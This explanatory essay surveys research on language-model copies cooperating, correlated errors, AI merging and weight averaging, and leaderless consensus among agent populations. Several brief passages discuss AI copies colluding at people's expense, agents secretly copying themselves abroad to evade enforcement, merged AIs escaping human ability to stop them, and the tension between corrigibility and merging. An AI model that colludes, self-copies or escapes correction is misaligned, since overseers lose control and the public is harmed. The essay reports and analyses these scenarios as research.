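In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner), a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that perfectly rational players who face the same problem will reach the same answer, so they can ignore the outcomes in which their choices differ. That leaves 3 each or 1 each, so he concluded that both should cooperate, and he called this reasoning superrationality.

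The dilemma is closely related to Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take a thousand dollars or leave it. The person also gets a million dollars if a predictor, whom the choice can't affect, has predicted that they will leave the thousand. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that one way to predict the choice is to put a replica of the person in the same situation and see what it does. Another person in that situation is a rough replica. If two prisoners can each take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million only if the other leaves theirs, each faces Newcomb's problem with the other as the predictor.

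The replica doesn't have to be a good one. With these sums, someone who treats their own choice as evidence about the other's should leave the thousand once they are more than 50.05% likely to choose alike. The payoffs in the earlier dilemma require a closer match. If the other player matches one's choice with probability p, the expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- defect: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

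Cooperating is worth more than defecting when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. At p = 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. Kundu and colleagues found a threshold of one half for the same payoffs because they assumed that the other player would certainly cooperate if the agent did, whereas here a cooperator might still meet a defector.

This calculation follows evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes. An agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so under this theory the usual argument for defecting still applies. Lewis took the causal side and held that defecting is rational even if the players are certain to choose alike.

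Leslie (1991) replied that one doesn't need causation with an exact double. If the double, in another half of the universe, is bound to do whatever Leslie does, then Leslie can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and considered it just as good for getting things done. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from learning theory. Its agents model themselves as part of the world they predict, so they can use their own plans to predict what similar agents will do. This can justify cooperating with a twin.

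Copies of a language model are not exact doubles in Leslie's sense, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Two copies of a model that cooperates in 90% of its runs will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the model cooperates in half its runs, they will match only half the time.

Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding, from its tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Training could have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer has many attempts by one model play the dilemma against each other, and half of them cooperate. The cooperators average 1.5 points and the defectors 3, so training that reinforces above-average attempts will favour defection, even though each attempt earns only 1 point per game once they all defect.

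### What models do when they face copies

Most models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments cooperated when similarity was high, and their written reasoning suggests they did so out of self-interest. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent.

Three models also cooperated almost every time from 10–30% similarity upwards when cooperation brought the other player a larger benefit, but multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference. The models most often assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect. On that assumption, cooperating is a small sacrifice for a chance at a large gain. If 10% similarity instead meant a 10% chance of matching, cooperating would make no sense, because the partner would usually do the opposite of what the model did.

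Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues' theory suggests one reason. It assumes that if one agent changed its strategy, each of the others would copy the change with probability b. They proved a limit on how much worse a stable outcome among n such agents can be than the best outcome they could reach by all acting alike. The limit is a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs, which at b = 0.95 is 5% for two agents but 62% for twenty. In some games, the shortfall is smaller than this limit.

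Other experiments have had less consistent results. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game in which each player received 10 points per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60% and the players split it equally. Each player would earn 16 points per round if both gave everything and 10 if both gave nothing, but a player got back only 0.8 of each point it gave.

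In the first study, Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. Three of the four models gave less to a supposed copy when told to put the common good first, and more when told to put their own points first. The differences reached about 4 points per round. They shrank in a second study, which used reworded prompts and no reminders of who the opponent was. In that study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave less to a supposed copy under most combinations of instructions.

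Only the third study had models play against actual copies of themselves, with four instances of one model in each game. Being told this led Claude Sonnet 4 to give up to 2.5 points more when its instructions put the common good first, but led Llama 4 to give less when it was instructed to be selfish. The cause is unclear because the models rarely mentioned playing against themselves, and the first two studies suggest that wording matters a great deal.

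In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including newer ones, in single-round games without communication. They told every model that the other players were running the same model. On their scale, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the others, which included the prisoner's dilemma.

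The 11 smaller models did reasonably well when both players gained by choosing the same action. When they had to choose different actions, several scored below −0.5, on a scale where −1 is the worst possible result. Two people who meet in a doorway have the same problem if they both step aside and then both step forward. Copies need something that distinguishes them, such as a number or a role, before they can take turns or divide up work. The smaller models also did poorly in teams once each agent had three actions to choose from, and most scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two larger models in teams because of the cost. They also didn't test models that were unaware of the copies, so the scores don't show how much that knowledge helped.

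Copies also share their model's general willingness to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) measured this for 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, with Anthropic's models at 69–72% and Google's at 8–57%. Copies that cooperate well with one another may do so at other people's expense, for instance by keeping prices high.

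### How many opinions do a thousand copies have?

Choosing alike can help copies cooperate, but it is a drawback when a group pools its judgements, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, such as the cost of a bridge, and the group takes the average. Each estimate has variance s², a measure of how widely it scatters around the truth. The errors of any two agents have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then

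s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. Since m independent agents would have a variance of s²/m, the group is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents:

| Copies | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.998 |

With r = 0.5, no number of copies beats two independent judges. With r = 0.1, the limit is ten.

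Voting has a similar problem. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, says that if voters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

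Copies fail the independence condition. Suppose each copy is right 75% of the time on three-quarters of questions, but only 15% of the time on the rest, where something it learned in training misleads it. Each copy is then right 60% of the time overall. But a large group will get nearly all of the first kind right and nearly all of the second kind wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 75%. The copies will also agree more on their wrong answers (85%) than on their right ones (75%), so a large majority isn't a sign that they are right.

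### Does mixing models help?

Models from different companies also make correlated errors, which limits the benefit of mixing them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between the two.

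Among models of similar accuracy, those from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than those from different companies on the first set of questions, and about 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A team of the best available models may therefore have less varied errors than its builder expects.

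Kim and colleagues also measured something closer to the r in the variance formula than these agreement rates are. They had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. At that level, no number of models is worth more than about one and a half independent judges. The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in the human's rating counts as an error that all the models share.

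Correlated errors also affect the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, which good independent judges would also have noticed.

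Nearly all models get some of the same questions wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller test, where all four models missed the same 6 of 46 hard science questions. Its repeated runs of each model also give some indication of how alike instances of one model are. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each model's runs mostly agreed with one another, with average agreement scores of about 0.85 and 0.78 out of 1. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the overlap between the two companies' models.

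Shared errors are a particular problem when one agent checks another's work. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with those of another model. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

Adding a second, less accurate model can make the group worse, even when its errors are different. Suppose the best model's estimates have variance 1 and another model's have variance 2. A simple average of the two beats the best model alone only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.35. At a correlation of 0.65, the average has a variance of about 1.2. Giving the better model more weight would help, but the group has to know which model is better.

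Mixed groups can also have trouble working together. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families on cooperative tasks. When agents could see each other's model family, they preferred to deal with agents from their own, although nothing in the task rewarded this. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they used 55% more tokens to reach a decision. Hiding the labels kept the groups from splitting by family. But agents can't use the fact that they are copies to cooperate if they don't know which of the others are copies, so hiding labels suits groups with a common goal better than groups with conflicting goals.

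## Could several agents merge into one?

Two agents with conflicting aims might avoid the problem of keeping promises by replacing themselves with a single agent that pursues a mixture of what both want. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this with the choice companies face between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone working for the company's interests instead of their own, which leads to losses that economists call agency costs.

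Dai argued that two AIs could merge without permanent losses from conflicting interests. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their aims, then hand over everything they know and own to it. They would have to check its aims only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. If this is right, a society of AIs might choose to merge into one. Agents that can't build a successor could instead each modify themselves to pursue the same combined aim, with a trusted third party checking the changes. Dai noted that this process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to check them.

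### Adding up what two agents want

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest average number. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a joint agent of this kind must maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof using fruit as an example.

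Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 for each of them. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. Her utility for an apple is then 0.6. Bob's utility for a strawberry, worked out the same way, is 0.7. A joint agent can toss a coin for them in two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
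| First lottery | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Second lottery | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither cares which lottery the agent chooses. If the agent respects their shared view, it must value the lotteries equally. With coconuts for both set at 0, the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry must therefore equal the value of giving only Ann her fruit plus the value of giving only Bob his. Ann's indifference also means that her apple is worth 0.6 times as much to the agent as a banana for her would be. The same goes for Bob, so the total is 0.6w₁ + 0.7w₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are what the agent thinks a banana for Ann and a banana for Bob are worth. In general, it maximises

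w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that the units of each utility function are arbitrary. Doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight wouldn't change any choice, so "equal weights" means nothing until the parties agree on a scale. Agents that wanted to merge would have to bargain over the weights, and an agent that expects to do well alone has reason to refuse a small weight.

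Some deals also can't be reached with a fixed pair of weights. Suppose two agents are dividing $100 and each values every dollar equally. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the money to the agent with the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, every split scores the same. To get a 60–40 split on average, the agents could draw the weights by lottery, with a 60% chance that the first agent gets the larger one.

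### When the agents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone assigns the same probabilities to uncertain events. For AIs that disagree about probabilities, Dai suggested averaging their beliefs as well as their utilities. Mongin and Pivato describe a theorem that rules this out as a general solution. If two parties differ in both beliefs and utilities but rank at least one pair of options the same way, no agent that maximises expected utility can always respect their shared preferences.

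In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. A robot that averaged their utilities would split the cake, since 20 + 20 is more than 30 + 0, giving each of them 20. But both would prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, because each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27.

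No fixed weights make the robot carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour.

Critch and Russell worked out what the robot should do instead if the aim is a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off. It has to judge each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. It also has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has since observed. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and make different forecasts of rain:

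| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forecast probability of rain | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Weight × forecast, if it rains | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| New weight after rain | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| New weight after a dry day | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The new weights are the products rescaled to add up to 1. If both parties made the same forecasts for a second day and it rained again, A's weight would rise to 0.9. Both parties have reason to accept this rule in advance, because each trusts its own forecast. Before the first day, each expects to end up with an average weight of about 0.69.

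The weights change by the same arithmetic as beliefs updated on evidence, but the evidence here is not about whose aims are better. A party with admirable aims but poor forecasts would lose most of its influence. The weights shift because the agent decides step by step. An agent that chose a complete plan at the start, using fixed weights and each party's own beliefs, would build the same bets into its plan. Dai suspected that AIs using this kind of decision theory could merge without having this problem.

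The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Agents that shared their evidence first might have less to bet on. A party that has lost its bets may want to leave the arrangement, a risk Critch and Russell mention for contracts. Full merging would remove that risk if the loser had already handed over its assets.

The work had a practical motive. An earlier version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), considers two countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI together. If they find it too hard to agree on what a shared system should do, they may rush to build rival systems and spend less time making them safe.

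### Would agents be able to merge?

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by combining their utility functions.

Neural networks may be hard to merge because they may not have utility functions that anyone could separate from the rest of the network. Dai replied that the agents could isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, without writing the function down, and build an agent that maximises a weighted average of the two outputs, though they would probably have to look inside those parts to settle the weights. If only some designs allowed this, Dai expected those designs to outcompete the others. That assumes they would be nearly as capable in other respects, which nobody has shown.

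Bargaining may be a bigger obstacle than enforcement. Children fight over toys and couples argue about chores because they disagree about how to divide them. Dai thought enforcement usually takes more resources, and pointed to the monitoring and infighting that increase as companies grow. Even war, often cited as a failure of bargaining, can result from a lack of enforcement. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise B's overall risk of conquest to 99%. This is a good argument that bargains need enforcement, but it doesn't explain how two agents would choose among the many enforceable bargains.

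Software agents might also be worse than people at keeping deals. A person has one body and can't easily hide from a court, but a program could copy itself to a server abroad and keep running. This is a particular problem for merging, because an agent that secretly keeps a copy of itself hasn't really merged. Agents could also vary more than people do in their aims and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict one another.

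Dai answered that designers can explore a much wider range of minds than evolution did, so some of those minds should be better at coordinating than people, and competition would favour them. Competition can also favour agents that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves, as it does in nature. Dai replied that the argument concerned cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, so it still depends on whether such mechanisms will work.

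Even if AIs eventually become able to merge, that ability may develop slowly. When they take over most important decisions, they might be only modestly better than people at coordinating. In that case, people would see power becoming concentrated and have time to respond. But AIs could still merge later, when people might no longer be able to stop them.

### Would merged agents still need laws?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. *Prefer Law To Values* compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thought people could live well on their savings if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people.

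In a later post, Dai objects that robots that could merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Efforts to preserve today's legal institutions into the AI era would then do little to protect people.

This objection is strongest if nearly all the robots merge. If several large blocs remained, they would still need rules among themselves, and even powerful blocs often lose less by obeying a legal system than by fighting. But Hanson's hope could fail even without any merging, because the rules might not cover people. European powers distrusted and fought one another in the nineteenth century, yet they agreed on how to divide up much of Africa without giving Africans the protections they gave one another.

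Dai also saw a problem for safety researchers who want to build corrigible AI, which lets people shut it down or change it. Suppose a corrigible AI wants to merge with one that isn't. If people can shut down the merged AI, the second AI's aims are at risk, and if they can't, the first AI has given up the property its designers wanted. The corrigible AI may therefore be unable to merge, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage if merging brings large benefits. To keep an AI competitive, safety methods would also have to preserve its ability to coordinate.

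AIs might not need to combine utility functions to coordinate on a large scale. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai's 2019 sequel, suggests that copies of an AI, all serving the same person, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now, because they would already share an aim.

### Averaging the weights of models

Developers already merge models, mainly to combine what the models have learned. The simplest method is to average the models' weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other, it becomes 0.3 in the merged model. The merged model, which researchers call a model soup, is no larger than either original.

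*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a soup made from one small language model. Its developers trained three copies in parallel on the same 6 billion tokens of high-quality text, varying the order of the data and how fast the copies learned. The average of the three did better on 500 maths problems than any of the copies or the original model.

Merging models by averaging their weights usually fails when they don't share a starting point. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that merged models scored close to random guessing when the originals were trained separately from scratch. When the originals instead continued training from the same model, the merged model slightly outperformed an ensemble, which runs all the models and combines their outputs.

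One reason is that networks can store the same skill in different places. Suppose unit 1 detects cats and unit 2 detects dogs in one network, and the reverse is true in the other. Both networks work, but averaging them gives two units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs. Copies that start from the same trained model tend to keep their units in the same roles. This is only part of the explanation, and *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) says it is still unclear why averaging works as well as it does.

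Two AIs from rival companies would therefore be poor candidates for a soup. Even copies of one model can pool their experience this way only if training has changed their weights. Most agents store what they learn while working as text in their memory, which averaging weights doesn't combine. A central AI that continually absorbs its copies' experience, as the writer Dwarkesh Patel imagines, would need a way to turn that experience into lasting changes.

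### Adding up specialised skills

A related method, task arithmetic, combines the changes that specialised training made. *Souper-Model* (2025) defines a task vector as a specialist's weights minus the weights of the model it started from. Adding several task vectors to the original model gives

merged weights = original weights + c₁ × (first task vector) + c₂ × (second task vector),

where c₁ and c₂ control how strongly each change counts. Subtracting a task vector can weaken a skill. If maths training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and coding training lowered it from 0.50 to 0.45, adding both changes in full gives 0.55. Each skill has partly undone what the other needed, which researchers call interference. Souper-Model notes that merging of this kind tends to get worse as the number of models grows.

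One refinement, TIES-Merging, discards small changes and then chooses the direction of each remaining one by a vote across the models, as *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If three specialists change a weight by +0.10, +0.08 and −0.05, the method chooses the positive direction and averages only the first two changes to get +0.09, whereas a plain average would give about +0.04. This keeps the majority's change strong but loses whatever the third specialist had learned there.

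Merged models can still fall well short of the specialists. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merged specialists that work with both images and text, and closed 67% of the gap between the original model and the specialists. If the original scored 40 and the specialists 70, the merged model would score about 60. The paper cites another study in which merging text-only specialists in equal proportions closed less than half the gap. *Strong Starts* used its merged model as the starting point for distillation, which takes more compute than merging.

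### Distilling several models into one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) describes two versions. In off-policy distillation, the teachers write answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. If the student writes "12 × 15 = 170", a teacher that is good at maths gives "170" a very low probability, and training makes the student less likely to write it. This corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which might never appear in a teacher's answers.

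By late 2026, several developers were using the on-policy version with more than one teacher. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a general model that learned from seven specialists, each of which supervised the questions in its own field. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) used four teachers, for code, maths, knowledge and following instructions, to train a model small enough to run on a phone. Its developers say they didn't train one model on everything directly because learning all the skills at once can pull the weights in conflicting directions, and learning them one after another can make the result depend on the order.

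Distillation takes more compute than averaging, because the developer has to run the teachers and train the student. Its advantage is that the student doesn't have to store a skill in the same place as its teacher. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites earlier research in which distillation did better than merging the weights of models trained from scratch.

A shared origin still helps. MNN-Pocket's teachers had the same design and vocabulary, which reduced mismatches with the student. In another project, the teachers all branched off from the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the paper on that project, measured how often the student's most likely next tokens were also among the teacher's, and found the teacher's corrections harder to use when the overlap was low.

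The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to combining different aims. It describes a student model with two teachers, one specialised in reasoning and agent tasks and the other in being helpful, safe and good at conversation. The type of task determined which teacher supervised the student, whereas the merged agent Dai described would weigh both sets of aims in every decision. The developer also controlled both teachers and chose the tasks, so neither side had to agree to anything. Rival agents that merged this way would first have to settle whose teacher supervises the cases where they disagree, which is much like bargaining over weights.

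## How large a group of agents can agree without a leader?

Agents that don't merge still have to settle shared choices, such as which file format to use. An orchestrator can decide for everyone. Without one, agents might agree by watching one another.

### Choosing between two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each group consisted of copies of one model and started evenly split between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. At each step, the researchers' program picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked which letter it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. The researchers used letters instead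 of options like "yes" and "no" because models chose "yes" more often, and the program swapped the letters at random to cancel out any remaining bias.

In one test, five of the models each played 20 runs in groups of 50 agents. Each run lasted until each agent had chosen about ten times. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in every run, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement, but the runs ended before it reached unanimity. In another test, a group of 150 Llama agents split in two whenever it failed to agree, and the resulting groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

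### A formula borrowed from magnets

Let m be the gap between the two sides as a share of the group, so that m is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for a 60–40 split in favour of k, and 1 if everyone supports k. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose k was close to

P(k) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β always joins the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

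Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others while heat disturbs it. The group settles where the agents' choices reproduce the split they see:

m = tanh(βm).

With β = 1.5, the solution is m ≈ 0.86, which puts 93% of the group on one side. If β is below 1, the only solution is an even split. If a group is split 60–40 and β = 1.5, each agent picks the larger side 65% of the time, so the majority grows. With β = 0.5, each agent picks it only 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks.

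Unanimity takes a stronger force, because even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), or roughly 5% at β = 1.5. In a group of 50, that alone would produce two or three dissenters on average, and the number settles at three or four because each dissenter shrinks the majority that the others see. The expected number of dissenters falls below one when β is above about ½ ln N, where N is the size of the group, which is also the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derived.

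| Majority force β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Share on the larger side once settled | Largest group likely to become unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% | – |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93% | 20 |
| 2 | 69% | 98% | 55 |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% | 400 |
| 3.5 | 80% | 99.9% | 1,100 |

Above the threshold, the time a group needs to become unanimous grows only with the logarithm of its size. Below the threshold, it grows exponentially with size, so a large group will practically never agree unanimously.

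### Why do larger groups stop agreeing?

The threshold rises slowly, from about 2 for 50 agents to 3.5 for 1,000. Most models' majority force fell as the group grew, which was the bigger problem. A model's critical size is the group size at which its force falls to the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues estimated it at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested.

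The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. But the trend line is based on at most eight models, and ability doesn't fully explain the differences between them. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, yet its critical size was less than a tenth as large. Cost also limited the evidence for the largest groups, so GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

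De Marzo and colleagues concluded that the majority force doesn't fall just because models lose count in a long list, and that the social wording of the original prompt mattered. They tested this by asking models which letter appeared more often in a list, with no mention of anyone's opinion. Longer lists didn't make most models much worse. On nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, though GPT-4 Turbo had a far stronger majority force.

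Itkin (*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, 2026) gave more weight to how models read the list. When GPT-4o received the totals as well as the list, its majority force stopped falling with group size. The force also held steady when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. The two studies are compatible if GPT-4o can find the majority when asked to but doesn't do so reliably when asked which option it supports.

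Some newer models may have no such limit. In Itkin's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slim majorities at every group size. Itkin also counted a DeepSeek model as having no critical size, because its force stayed at about 1.9 and a force above 1 always produces a lasting majority. However, a force of 1.9 is enough to bring only about 45 agents to unanimity, and a larger group would settle with about 97% on one side. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, likewise found that the force of three newer models tended to stay level or rise as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

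### Are these groups larger than human ones?

Among primates, species with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. Robin Dunbar extended this pattern to humans and estimated that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships, a figure known as Dunbar's number. *Opinion polarization from compression-based decision making* (2026) gives ranges of 100 to 200 from primate research and 100 to 300 from studies of social networks. De Marzo and colleagues used 200 in their comparison. The group-size limits for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are above all of these figures, while those for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o are below them.

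The comparison is weak, though, because Dunbar's number is about relationships, and the agents had none. They also saw a complete list of everyone's choices, which members of a large human group rarely do. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* calls Dunbar's number "debated" and points out that people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals. Nobody gave people the same task, and a stadium full of people watching a live count of votes for k and z might well settle on one too. A University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, therefore goes too far when it uses Dunbar's number to conclude that language models are better than people at reaching a shared solution.

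### Conventions that spread from pair to pair

Agents can also agree without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent in a pair named one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games and wasn't told in its prompt that it belonged to a larger population.

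All four models that Ashery and colleagues tested developed a shared convention, and three of them did so within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agreed at a similar speed. In a version with only two letters, agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. A letter that gets ahead by chance therefore produces more matches, so more agents adopt it.

Since the letters were equally good, each should have had the same chance of winning, but some won far more often than others. This happened even with models that showed no preference at the start. With the letters Q and M, for example, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so a test of a single agent with an empty memory would have missed the bias. Agents began to favor M after two mismatches. Those that had played M and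 then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, agents in the most common situations chose M 56% of the time overall, and later games reinforced the lead.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words for every possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate much larger populations. Chance mattered less as the populations grew. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favoured word won 60% of the time among 3 agents, 72% among 10, 98% among 100 and always among 1,000. Groups could also reverse their members' initial preference. With another pair of words, Llama agents with no memory preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

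Nearly all of these populations reached agreement, including very large ones. The main exceptions were large Llama populations with two of the eleven word pairs. Flint and colleagues stress that their setting differs from one where every agent sees the whole group. An agent in the naming game read about at most five past games, however large the population was, while an agent choosing between k and z had to read a list that grew with the group. The critical sizes in the first study may therefore reflect that way of sharing information more than they reflect language models in general. The reward for matching could also have helped the naming-game populations agree.

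### How many agents does it take to change a convention?

Ashery and colleagues also took populations that had already settled on a convention and added agents that always used the alternative letter. If there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. In theoretical models, the necessary share is 10 to 40% of a population, and in an experiment with people it was 25%.

For language models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the convention. The lowest figure came from a population of 48 Llama 3 70B agents, where one committed agent was enough. Conventions that a model tended to adopt anyway took more committed agents to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured convention without any committed agents. A group that agrees on a convention may therefore not keep it, and the threshold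 for people is a poor guide to the threshold for a particular model.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

De Marzo tells Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Any agreement is a success when the options are equally good, but following the majority can spread a mistake when one of them is wrong. Dolan describes an experiment in which models judged simple pictures, for instance by saying which of two lines was as long as a third. The models were always right on their own, but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more when the group supposedly consisted of scientists or judges than children or chatbots.

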